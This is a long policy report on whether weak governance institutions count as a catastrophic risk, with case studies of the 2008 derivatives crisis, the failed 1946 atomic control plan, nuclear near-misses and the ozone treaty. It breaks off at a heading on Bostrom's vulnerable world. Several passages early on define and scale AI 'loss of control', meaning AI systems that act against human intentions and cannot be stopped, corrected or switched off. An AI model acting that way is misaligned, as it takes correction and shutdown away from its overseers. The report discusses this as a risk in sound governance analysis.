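# Whether societies' failure to build governance institutions is a catastrophic risk

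## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Some philosophers, lawyers and policy researchers argue that governments, courts, regulators and international bodies cannot notice and act on the dangers of powerful new technologies quickly enough, and that their failure to adapt is one of the gravest dangers humanity faces. In the debate about artificial intelligence (AI), the claim is usually that societies may not build adequate oversight of advanced AI in time, and that this danger deserves as much attention as the danger of AI systems escaping human control.

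The idea predates today's AI. In the 1980s the astronomer Carl Sagan attributed the new threats to human survival to humanity's power growing faster than its wisdom. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord built his book *The Precipice* (2020) on this idea, arguing that the widening gap between power and wisdom exposes the future to ever more risk. He extended the comparison to institutions in a conversation published as *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). He said that humanity's power grows exponentially on many measures, but that few people would say the same of its wisdom or its "institutional ability".

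People who make the claim can mean any of three things by it:

- Institutional failure can itself be the catastrophe. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody can remove would be an example.
- Institutional failure can be a risk factor. Nobody dies of a missing regulator, but a pandemic, a war or a loss of control over AI becomes likelier without one.
- Institutions can be the place where extra effort does most good. On this view the next million dollars, or the next capable graduate, reduces total danger more in governance than in technical research.

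Evidence for one of these does not establish the others. A permanent world dictatorship would be a catastrophe, yet its surveillance might make engineered pandemics rarer. Weak oversight of laboratories makes a pandemic more likely but harms nobody until a pathogen escapes. A large risk factor can also be a poor choice of problem to work on, because thousands of people are already working on it or because nobody knows how to change it. Conversely, a small risk factor can be a good choice. Wiblin and colleagues note that the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty against germ weapons, had four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's. Funding a few more staff there might achieve a good deal even if the treaty's weakness accounts for only a small part of the total risk.

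Critics fairly object that defenders of all three versions can describe almost any disaster as a failure of governance, since somebody could usually have forbidden whatever caused it. Stated that loosely, the claim could never turn out false. It becomes testable only when its defenders name a specific institution and say what it would have done.

### Terms and thresholds

From here on, "governance institution" means a lasting body or set of rules, such as a regulator, court, treaty or inspectorate, that can detect a danger, decide what to do and enforce the decision. Advisory panels and summit declarations do not qualify. A governance failure exists where rules and oversight are missing, too weak or too slow to manage a danger.

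A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its designers or users did not intend. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, compared definitions of "loss of control" from laws, expert statements and the technical literature and found no consensus. The definition in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models leaves open the possibility that people regain control, while the one in the International AI Safety Report, a review by a large international group of experts, requires that there be no clear way to regain it. Stix and colleagues propose a scale with three levels, from least to most severe. "Deviation" does some harm and is fairly easy to contain.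 "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction.

They also distinguish misalignment from loss of control. Misalignment is one possible cause of loss of control, and another is malfunction, which could still occur after researchers had solved the alignment problem. They therefore recommend emergency plans, rules on acceptable deployment and close monitoring regardless of technical progress. If they are right, solving alignment would not remove the need for institutions.

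In this report, "catastrophic" means causing more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, unless a source sets its own threshold. A survey of 272 experts on AI risk used the same definition. The death threshold is much higher than the financial one. American agencies value a statistical life at more than $10 million when they assess safety rules, so a million deaths are valued at more than $10 trillion, over a hundred times the financial threshold. Hurricane Katrina alone caused more than $100 billion in losses in 2005. Other writers use higher or different thresholds. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, refers to several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order, and *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the research, states that the term "global catastrophic risk" has no single precise definition.

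An existential catastrophe is much worse, because it means human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The usual explanation of how a bad government could become an existential catastrophe without killing everyone is lock-in, where a social or political order becomes practically impossible to change. Another route would be gradual disempowerment, where AI replaces people in economies, states and cultures, and humans slowly and in the end irreversibly lose influence over them.

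### The 2015 list of twelve risks

Pamlin and Armstrong's *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, published by the Global Challenges Foundation in 2015, was an early and prominent attempt to put governance in the same class of risk as AI. It covers risks with a potentially "infinite" impact, meaning that civilisation collapses into great suffering and never recovers, or that all human life ends. It sorts the twelve risks into four groups. The current risks are climate change, nuclear war, ecological catastrophe, pandemics and the collapse of the global economic and social system. Asteroids and super-volcanoes are risks from outside human control. The emerging risks are AI, synthetic biology, nanotechnology and "unknown consequences". The fourth group, global policy risk, contains only "future bad global governance".

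Armstrong, who wrote the chapter on the twelve risks, limited this entry to problems that arise "almost exclusively from bad policy choices". He divided these into failures to solve major solvable problems, such as enduring absolute poverty, and policies that make things worse, such as a global totalitarian state. In the narrower summary at the front, Pamlin and Armstrong describe threats from a future system of global governance that adopts destructive policies in response to the other challenges. Enduring poverty hardly fits that description, so Pamlin and Armstrong put governance on the list without settling what the entry contained.

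Pamlin and Armstrong could not estimate the probability that bad global governance would have an infinite impact, or even reach the lesser threshold at which one might begin. They listed both as "Not available". For AI, they gave 0–10% over the next hundred years. Their reasons for leaving out governance still hold: long-term political forecasts have a poor record and are influenced by the forecaster's values, there is very little relevant data, and no impartial scale ranks lasting poverty or tyranny against billions of deaths. The missing estimate therefore does not mean that they thought bad governance less likely than an AI disaster. The AI figure was not solid either, since they traced it to a small group of estimators, many of whom were passionate about the subject.

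A deeper difficulty is that the entries overlap. In a later chapter, Pamlin and Armstrong write that governance disasters can worsen every other risk on the list and that better institutions would help with all of them. That makes governance a risk factor, although the list counts it as a separate threat. Their AI chapter, for example, describes a model in which rival teams race to build the first powerful AI and skimp on safety because no enforceable agreement holds them back. An accident in such a race would count toward the 0–10% for AI, but it would equally be a consequence of the missing agreement. Nobody can work out from such a list how much of the AI risk is due to governance failure.

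The foundation had a stake in the answer, since it already held that the world's greatest problems "appear insurmountable" without an international body able to make decisions. Its report still acknowledged that this remedy carries a danger, because coordination among nations is essential for building both good and bad systems of global governance, and mass surveillance could serve either.

### Risks and risk factors

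Ord's *The Precipice* helps sort out the overlap by distinguishing existential risks from risk factors. An existential risk is a threat, such as an asteroid, that could itself destroy humanity or its long-term potential. A risk factor is a condition that makes other catastrophes more likely without being one itself. The EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* also defines a security factor, which is a condition that makes an existential catastrophe less likely. A capable regulator would be a security factor, and its absence would be a risk factor.

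To measure a factor, Ord imagines pressing a button that removes it and asks how far the total risk would fall:

contribution of a factor = (total risk as things stand) − (total risk with the factor removed)

Ord's own example is war between great powers. He puts the total existential risk over the coming century at one in six and guesses that removing every chance of such a war would cut it by about a tenth, or 1.7 percentage points. That exceeds his estimate for all natural risks combined, even though most of it comes from the effects of rivalry on cooperation and weapons building. These are rough personal judgements, and the conditions behind them change. In a later update to the book, Ord describes a heightened chance of nuclear war.

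No comparable figure exists for weak governance, but Ord's estimate for AI shows how to calculate one. He gives a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future, which makes the overall risk 10%. Suppose, for illustration, that competent regulators and a working treaty would lower the 20% to 12%. The risk from AI would then be 0.5 × 0.12, or 6%, so weak institutions would account for four of the ten points. If the same institutions would also cut the risk from engineered pandemics, which Ord puts at one in thirty, from about 3.3% to 2.3%, weak institutions would contribute about five points in all, roughly three times Ord's figure for great-power war.

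The four percentage points in this example come from both AI and weak institutions, so adding "loss of control, 10%" to "governance failure, 5%" counts them twice. When a governance failure causes harm through AI, there is no clear way to say which of the two is the greater danger, but one can compare how much risk each remedy would remove.

Factors overlap with each other in the same way. If the four points arise only because companies race one another and no regulator stops them, ending the race would remove all four points, and so would supplying the regulator. Doing both would still remove only four. Ord points out that the contributions of risk factors need not add up to the total, so a large number for one factor does not shrink the others.

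The size of the underlying risk also matters. Raising a 10% risk by a tenth adds a full percentage point, while multiplying a risk of one in 10,000 by ten adds less than a tenth of a point. Weak governance is therefore a large factor only if it affects the large risks, and someone who thinks losing control of AI is very unlikely has less reason to worry about the lack of AI regulators for that reason.

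This arithmetic is not enough to decide where to work, because a risk factor's contribution measures only importance, and Ord also judges a field by its tractability and how far others neglect it. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he considers his own concept dangerous for this reason. Better education and better politics affect nearly everything, so people could use the idea to justify general good works and drift away from neglected, specific problems where they could achieve more. He does not conclude that work on institutions should wait, and *What is existential security?* quotes a passage in which he lists near-term changes to norms and institutions alongside direct work on the most pressing risks.

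### Why institutions fall behind

If weak institutions are a risk factor, the right remedy depends on why they are weak. The classic explanation is the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society could steer it easily, but nobody yet knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, users and whole industries depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and costly.

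According to a contributor to Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, Collingridge saw more promise in keeping decisions flexible or reversible than in better prediction, so that society can correct mistakes once they appear. The contributor points out that for some harms, correction comes too late. The approach therefore suits a chatbot that gives bad medical advice better than an AI system that people can no longer switch off.

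A related difficulty is the pacing problem, the tendency of technology to change faster than the law and oversight that apply to it. In *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, published by ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology, Lan Xue of Tsinghua University says that "technology moves very fast, and the world of governance is moving much slower". A legislature that could pass a law in a week would escape the pacing problem but would still face Collingridge's, because it would not know what to put in the law.

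The lag is easiest to measure in standards, the technical documents that set out how a company can comply with a rule. Chris Meserole, who heads the industry body Frontier Model Forum, complained in the same ITU publication that the international standard for AI risk management had taken four to five years. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated in October 2026, the law was published in July 2024, was amended in 2026 and will take full effect in 2028. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reported that the first harmonised standard on quality management for high-risk AI systems, EN 18286:2026, was officially recognised on 19 October 2026. That was more than five years after the Commission's proposal, whereas ChatGPT reached a hundred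 million users in under two months.

The slow passage of the EU's AI Act had one advantage. The Commission's 2021 draft had no chapter on general-purpose models such as the ones behind ChatGPT, and the Council and the Parliament added one during the negotiations. A faster procedure might well have produced a law that left out the systems people now worry about most. To prove that a long delay is a governance failure, one therefore has to show that it left a particular danger unmanaged.

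Ignorance and slowness do not explain every case. An article in Just Security gives three other reasons why so much discussion of AI governance has led to so little regulation. First, power has moved to private companies. Academic institutions released most machine-learning models in 2014, while in 2022 industry released all but three of the dozens of significant ones. Second, most states fear that strict rules would drive innovation elsewhere. Third, the international machinery for solving shared problems works badly, as the climate negotiations have shown. On this account, those with the power to regulate AI have the least interest in doing so, and quicker lawmaking and better foresight would not change that.

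### A worked example: derivatives and the crisis of 2008

The American market in over-the-counter derivatives is a useful example because it shows how the parts of the claim are connected in a case that is already over. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a loan is repaid. "Over the counter" means that two parties deal privately instead of on an exchange, so no outsider sees how much anyone owes. The most harmful kind was the credit default swap, in which the seller takes a regular fee and promises to pay if a bond or a bundle of loans fails.

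Brooksley Born, who chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal regulator of futures markets, saw the danger early. In May 1998 she publicly asked whether this derivatives market needed new rules. The Treasury secretary and the chairmen of the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission immediately objected. They feared that merely asking would cast doubt on the legality of existing contracts, and they trusted large, expert firms to police one another. That autumn the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed while holding a huge derivatives book, but Congress still temporarily barred Born's agency from acting. The Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which President Clinton signed in December 2000, made the exemption permanent. It removed most of the market from the authority of both commissions and overrode state gambling laws that might have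 applied.

The notional value of contracts outstanding worldwide then grew sevenfold, from about $95 trillion at the end of 2000 to about $673 trillion in June 2008. Notional value is the sum on which the parties calculate their payments, and it greatly overstates what they could lose. Gross market value, the cost of replacing all the contracts at current prices, is a better guide to possible losses. It rose from about $3 trillion to about $20 trillion over the same period.

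The insurance group AIG had sold swaps covering roughly half a trillion dollars of credit risk without setting aside initial collateral. Nearly $80 billion of that related to securities built largely on mortgages. When house prices fell, AIG's customers demanded collateral it did not have. On 16 September 2008 the Federal Reserve offered AIG a loan of $85 billion, and the government's total commitment reached about $182 billion. Taxpayers got this back with a profit of almost $23 billion, so the cost of the rescue is not a measure of the damage from the crisis. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported in 2013 that estimates of the output the United States lost through the crisis ranged from several trillion dollars to more than $10 trillion.

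How much of that came from the missing regulator is disputed. Congress had set up a ten-member Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, whose majority reported in January 2011 that the crisis had been avoidable. The majority, all six of them appointed by Democratic leaders, found "widespread failures in financial regulation and supervision" and called the 2000 act "a key turning point in the march toward the financial crisis". The four Republican appointees dissented. Three of them, Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas, blamed a worldwide credit bubble together with several other causes, and pointed out that European countries with quite different rules had also suffered housing bubbles and bank failures. The fourth, Peter Wallison, held that the crisis would not have happened without the federal government's policy of promoting risky home loans.

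The dissents weaken the majority's case without overturning it. A regulator able to demand reports and collateral would very probably have noticed AIG's position and limited it. But it would have done nothing about the bad mortgages, which the Federal Reserve already had the power to restrict and largely left alone. AIG also lost about $20 billion through securities lending by insurance companies that state regulators supervised. Oversight of derivatives would probably have made the crisis smaller and less chaotic without preventing it.

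An official had raised the question ten years before the crash, and Congress responded by legislating against oversight, so it is also hard to describe the episode as a pacing problem, in which technology moves too fast for the law. The explanation that fits best combines Collingridge's early ignorance, since sensible people sincerely doubted that harm would come, with the influence of an industry that was making a lot of money.

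The political scientist Daniel Drezner argued in *The System Worked* (2014) that global governance performed well after the crash. World trade and industrial production recovered much faster than after 1929. Governments mostly avoided raising trade barriers, and in April 2009 the leaders of the G20 group of large economies agreed to triple the International Monetary Fund's lending resources to $750 billion. Eric Helleiner gave the G20 much less credit in *The Status Quo Crisis* (2014). He assigned the main role to the US Federal Reserve, whose dollar loans to other central banks exceeded $550 billion at their peak. In both accounts, an institution with money and authority acted in time, and the slump did not become a second Great Depression. The same crisis is therefore evidence that a missing institution made a disaster worse and that working institutions limited it.

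The losses were many times the $100 billion threshold but fell far short of an existential catastrophe. World output shrank slightly in 2009 and was growing again in 2010. That July, Congress passed the Dodd–Frank Act, which brought most of the derivatives market under federal oversight. Financial laws have often been passed after losses in this way. The contributor to Just Security expects AI to follow the same pattern, with institutions that might have prevented a first emergency being created afterward to prevent the next. This can happen only if people can recover from the first emergency.

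### Four questions

The steps used in the derivatives case apply to any other case, including the failed 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy, arguments about AI decades from now, and what American and European authorities did about frontier models in 2026.

1. Which institution was missing? A useful answer names a body or a rule, the powers it would have had and who could have created it at the time. An existing body that left its powers unused counts as well, as the Federal Reserve's handling of mortgages shows.
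2. What followed? This asks for the record of events, kept apart from forecasts of what might still come.
3. Would a better institution have changed the outcome? Here other causes need a hearing, and so does luck. Ord draws a helpful distinction in his discussion of climate change. Cuts in emissions lowered the danger, whereas new evidence on how strongly the climate responds to them showed that it had been lower all along. A disaster that fails to arrive may likewise be an institution's achievement, or it may never have been likely.
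4. How bad was the outcome, or how bad could it be? The two lines to measure against are a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. For a finished case historians and auditors can supply the figure. For AI most of the answer still consists of estimates, and each is only as good as the method of the person who made it.

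## Atomic weapons: the international control plan that failed in 1946

In the summer of 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it had about nine. Its government had already promised to seek international control of atomic technology, and in January the United Nations had set up an Atomic Energy Commission to work out how. The missing institution in this case is the Atomic Development Authority, which American officials designed that spring but nobody ever founded. It would have had its own mines, factories and laboratories.

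### Ownership instead of inspection

Five consultants to the State Department designed the plan. David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power company called the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the group, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer contributed many of the ideas. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, oversaw the work, so historians call the result the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

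Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, first considered and unanimously rejected the obvious scheme, in which nations promise not to build bombs and inspectors check that they comply. Making fuel for power stations involves most of the same steps as making bombs, so an inspector would have to judge a country's intentions. By one estimate, a single uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. Able scientists would not want such dreary work, and inspectors who did no research of their own could not look for a factory built on a principle they had never heard of. Each nation would also fear that its rivals were cheating, and so have a reason to cheat first.

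The consultants proposed transferring the dangerous activities from countries to an international authority. It would own the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant that could produce bomb material and do its own research, while countries kept the safer uses under licence. Violations would be much easier to detect, because any enrichment plant outside the authority's control would break the treaty, whatever its owner intended. The authority would also spread its plants around the world so that no country would have all of them if the arrangement collapsed. The scheme depended on uranium being indispensable for atomic energy. Barnard and colleagues conceded that control would be vastly harder if atomic energy could come "from clay or iron", a possibility close to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's later thought experiment about easily made nuclear weapons.

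Parts of the technical case turned out to be wrong. The consultants hoped to "denature" nuclear fuel by adding material that made it useless for bombs. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes this as technically impossible. Uranium was also more common than people thought in 1946, and *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) states that this had made control of the mines unworkable by the 1950s. An authority founded in 1946 would probably have needed a new design within ten years.

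### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch did not want to be a mere "messenger boy," so he changed the plan to leave more of the mining and refining to private industry, and he insisted that violators be punished. In his speech of 14 June 1946, *The Baruch Plan*, he told the UN commission that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which left no time for long debate. He therefore wanted the five permanent members of the Security Council to give up their veto in cases of atomic violations.

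Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought this clause pointless because, if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it regardless of the voting rules. The clause also made Soviet agreement harder to get, because the Soviet Union had made the veto a condition of joining the United Nations.

The order of the steps was an even bigger problem. The authority would begin by surveying the world's uranium, including the Soviet Union's, while the United States would stop making bombs only once the control system was working. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets had only two things to bargain with, their scientific progress and their uranium reserves, both unknown to the Americans. Baruch was asking them to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue with the plan.

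Five days after the speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed reversing the steps. Every country would first renounce atomic weapons and destroy its stocks within three months. Each government would punish violators under its own law, and the veto would stay. Only the United States had any stocks, so Goldschmidt's *A forerunner of the NPT?* (1986) likened the proposal to unilateral American disarmament.

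Baruch forced a vote on 30 December. The commission adopted the American principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported the vote as a triumph for the American plan. But the plan then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. Baruch resigned soon afterwards.

In June 1947 Gromyko went further and proposed an international inspectorate that would periodically visit mines and plants and investigate suspected violations. Goldschmidt, then scientific adviser to the French delegation, wrote home the next day that the odds of agreement had risen from one in ten thousand to perhaps one in fifty. But Gromyko still wanted the ban in force before any inspector arrived, and the commission's majority rejected the offer in April 1948. Goldschmidt helped draft the rejection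 and later regretted it as "a case of the better being the enemy of the good". The Soviet Union never again offered to open its territory to that extent. The commission reported deadlock in May 1948, stopped work in 1949 and was formally dissolved in 1952.

### Could anyone have built it?

The UN set up its commission less than six months after Hiroshima, and the weapon's danger was already obvious. The pacing problem and the early ignorance Collingridge described therefore explain little of the failure.

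Zaidi and Dafoe argue that several causes were each enough to make the plan fail. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown it where to bomb Soviet plants. Neither government much wanted the deal. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. In August 1945, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway quotes Gromyko's judgement, forty years later, that Stalin would never have given up the bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first one in August 1949.

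Goldschmidt suggests a more modest alternative, in which the two sides took the 1947 offer seriously and might have reached some agreement before the hydrogen bomb arrived, leaving two nuclear powers with small arsenals. He finds even that doubtful with the Cold War under way. Zaidi and Dafoe think an agreement would have required radically different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 and a more accommodating successor.

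A working authority would also have carried risks. In a 1962 essay, the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a disarmed world would still know how to make bombs, so a crisis could start a race to rearm in which the winner would have a strong reason to strike first. Baruch's warning about a seized plant points to the same danger. Some Americans were also ready to go to war over the plan. In *If Russia Strikes* (1949), the military analyst George Eliot urged Washington to tell Moscow to accept the plan or have its atomic facilities bombed.

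### What came later

Governments did create other institutions later, but by then the arsenals were far larger. The totals below are rounded from estimates by the Federation of American Scientists, and the later ones include retired warheads waiting to be dismantled.

| Year | Event | Warheads worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | American proposal for an Atomic Development Authority | about 9 |
| 1957 | Foundation of the International Atomic Energy Agency | about 6,000 |
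| 1968 | Signing of the Non-Proliferation Treaty | nearly 40,000 |
| 1972 | First US-Soviet limits on strategic missiles | over 40,000 |
| 1986 | Peak | about 70,000 |
| 1991 | Signing of START I | roughly 50,000 |
| 2010 | Signing of New START | roughly 20,000 |
| 2026 | Expiry of New START | roughly 12,000 |

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) grew out of President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, in which he offered to share civilian nuclear technology. The agency mostly checks that countries are not diverting civilian material to bombs, an approach the consultants of 1946 thought inadequate. It owns no mines and runs no power plants. Summerscales notes that some countries that received civilian help, including India and Pakistan, later built weapons.

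The Non-Proliferation Treaty gave the agency's inspectors much more to do. Five countries that already had the bomb kept it and promised to negotiate towards disarmament, while the other members renounced it and accepted inspection. By 1986, 127 countries without nuclear weapons had joined, and Goldschmidt remarks that they had done what he and his colleagues had called "completely unrealistic" in 1948. President Kennedy had feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, and in 2026 nine have it. American promises to defend allies such as Japan and West Germany partly explain the low number, but the treaty's record is still the best evidence that a nuclear institution changed the outcome.

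Institutions did much less to restrain the two superpowers. Their 1972 agreement froze the number of missile launchers but let them put more warheads on each missile, and the world total of warheads kept rising for 14 years. The deep cuts came only when the Cold War was ending. START I set limits and provided for inspections, but only after relations had improved.

New START, the last of these limits, held the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each until it expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep observing the limits, but the United States declined because it wanted a better agreement that included China. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. When the six months were up, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ,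 reported that the two governments were not talking at all. Its headline, which translates as "How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good", used the same proverb as Goldschmidt.

On 19 November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen and announced a "dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". Daryl Kimball called this "useful but woefully insufficient" in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The same three countries, with Britain and France, have held such a dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. The Non-Proliferation Treaty remains in force, but no treaty caps any nuclear power's strategic arsenal.

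### The submarine B-59, October 1962

On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers were hunting a Soviet submarine, B-59, in the Atlantic. Their crews did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. To make it surface, they dropped practice depth charges about as powerful as hand grenades. Washington had told Moscow three days earlier what this signal meant, but the submarine's officers apparently never got the message. They had lost contact with Moscow, the batteries were nearly flat and the temperature on board had passed 45°C.

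Vadim Orlov, a radio intelligence officer on board, later recalled that Captain Valentin Savitsky thought a war might already have started and ordered his crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. After talking to two other officers, one of them Vasili Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, Savitsky calmed down and surfaced the boat.

Orlov described a conversation, not the formal veto by Arkhipov that popular accounts often report, and the captain of another submarine on the same mission doubted that Savitsky ever gave the order. In Arkhipov's own account, the most dangerous moment came after the submarine surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over it, firing and blinding the men on the bridge with searchlights. He thought a captain could easily have dived and concluded that he was under attack.

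Soviet rules reserved the decision to use nuclear weapons for Moscow, but as far as the surviving accounts show, no lock on the torpedo enforced them. The main barrier to its use was the judgement of the officers on board, and Arkhipov could easily have been on one of the other submarines. A modest institution would have helped a great deal. The two governments set up a direct communications link in 1963 and agreed on rules and signals for their navies at sea in 1972.

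### The false alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, then four more. Relations between the two countries were already very bad, and less than four weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board.

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command centre south of Moscow, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reported a malfunction. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds rather than the flames of missile engines.

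Petrov was the first of several safeguards. He had no authority to launch anything, and the radars would have failed to confirm the attack if the alarm had gone further. The Russian mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that a decision to retaliate would have required confirmation from several systems. The mission had an interest in saying so, and nobody knows how nervous leaders would have behaved in the few minutes before the radars could confirm or rule out an attack. But the Soviet military had at least built a cross-check against false alarms, while the crew of B-59 had no way to check what was happening above them. No international body played a part in either case. In 2000 the American and Russian presidents agreed to open a joint centre in Moscow for sharing warning data, but it never opened.

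### What survival can prove

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, even though the international authority was never created and countries built tens of thousands of warheads. The reassuring reading is that the authority's absence was regrettable but not catastrophic. The other is that the policy was dangerous and the world was lucky.

A simple calculation shows how little survival settles. If the chance of nuclear war is the same every year, then

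chance of surviving *n* years = (1 − annual chance of war)ⁿ

Seventy-seven years have passed since the first Soviet test. If the annual chance of nuclear war had been 0.1%, the probability of avoiding one for that long would have been about 93%. At 1% a year it would have been about 46%, making war more likely than not, and at 4% it would have been only about 4%. The absence of a nuclear war is therefore good evidence against an annual risk of 4% or more, but it is only about twice as likely under a 0.1% risk as under a 1% risk.

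The record of survival is also hard to interpret because a war that killed everyone would have left nobody to observe it. Anyone looking back would see an unbroken record of survival, however large the risk had been. This matters less for nuclear war than for an asteroid that wipes out humanity, because most nuclear wars would leave people alive to report them.

Zaidi and Dafoe advise studying the many moments within a single historical episode to learn more from it, instead of treating its outcome as the main evidence. The near-disasters are such moments, but they are hard to interpret. False alarms and misread signals happened, and people caught them each time. Nobody can estimate the probability of disaster from them without knowing how often a different officer would have acted differently.

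The possible harm is less uncertain. A war that destroyed several large cities would kill more than a million people within days. Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* (2022) that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine after smoke blocked the sunlight. Other researchers think much less smoke would reach the upper atmosphere. Few expect extinction, and in *The Precipice* Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war at about one in a thousand over the next century.

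### Deterrence as a substitute

Defenders of nuclear deterrence doubt that luck explains much. They argue that once each side can absorb a first strike and still destroy its attacker, starting a war becomes suicidal, and leaders understand this without any world authority. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1981 that new nuclear states would become more cautious for the same reason. The record gives this view some support. The great powers fought two world wars in the 31 years before Hiroshima and have fought none in the 81 years since. If deterrence is the reason, abolishing the bomb in 1946 might have led to conventional wars that killed millions.

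John Mueller, another political scientist, replied in 1988 that the memory of the Second World War and satisfaction with the postwar order would have kept the peace anyway. Deterrence also depends on people making deliberate choices with roughly accurate information. Savitsky, however, was exhausted, cut off and possibly convinced that war had begun. The direct link and the naval rules were created to deal with such situations, so deterrence has relied on institutions.

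*Atomic Audit*, a 1998 Brookings Institution study, estimated that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion on nuclear weapons from 1940 to 1996. This is more than fifty times the $100 billion threshold for a catastrophe, but the spending counts as a loss only if the weapons did not bring about a worthwhile peace.

Zaidi and Dafoe also give a reason why deterrence may not carry over to AI. They see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being an advantage, whereas more warheads add little to a country's security once it can reliably strike back.

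### The ozone treaty of 1987

With the Montreal Protocol, governments built an institution in time. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. In May 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments signed the protocol on 16 September 1987, and it took effect in January 1989.

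The first version only required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Because it provided for regular scientific reviews, members could tighten it, and by 1992 they had agreed that rich countries would stop production by 1996. A fund paid for poorer countries to convert their factories. Limits on trade with non-members gave holdouts a reason to join, and every UN member state eventually did.

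The world has since phased out about 99% of the controlled ozone-depleting substances. A UN-backed scientific assessment in 2022 expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the treaty will prevent about 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. If that is roughly right, the institution averted a catastrophe even by the standard of a million deaths. It has also coped with cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the authorities there acted.

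CFCs were easier to control than the bomb for several reasons. A few chemical companies made most of them, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. DuPont resisted regulation for years but supported international limits in 1986, when it could expect to sell the substitutes. The evidence was also unusually visible, since the public saw satellite images of the Antarctic ozone "hole" before the treaty was agreed. Scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused the hole, and the negotiators relied mainly on models of global ozone loss, but the images helped keep up the pressure.

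Like CFCs, atomic energy had few producers, and Hiroshima was more visible evidence of the danger than any satellite image. But atomic energy had no acceptable substitute, and the incentives were different. A country that stopped making CFCs reduced its own citizens' risk of cancer even if some others continued, whereas a country that scrapped its bombs would have been in danger if a rival secretly kept a few. Inspections might have ruled this out, but in 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on terms for them.

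## Bostrom's vulnerable world: missing global governance as the root danger

Governments could at least try to control atomic weapons, because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are slow and costly to make. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if bombs had been easy to make. He concludes that a world with today's police forces and weak international bodies would probably not have survived, and that some future invention may put it in the same position. The EA Forum's *Vulnerable world hypothesis* traces an early version of the idea to a speech about nuclear war that the philosopher Bertrand Russell gave in the House of Lords in 1945. Bostrom's argument covers any technology, not only nuclear weapons.

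### The urn of inventions

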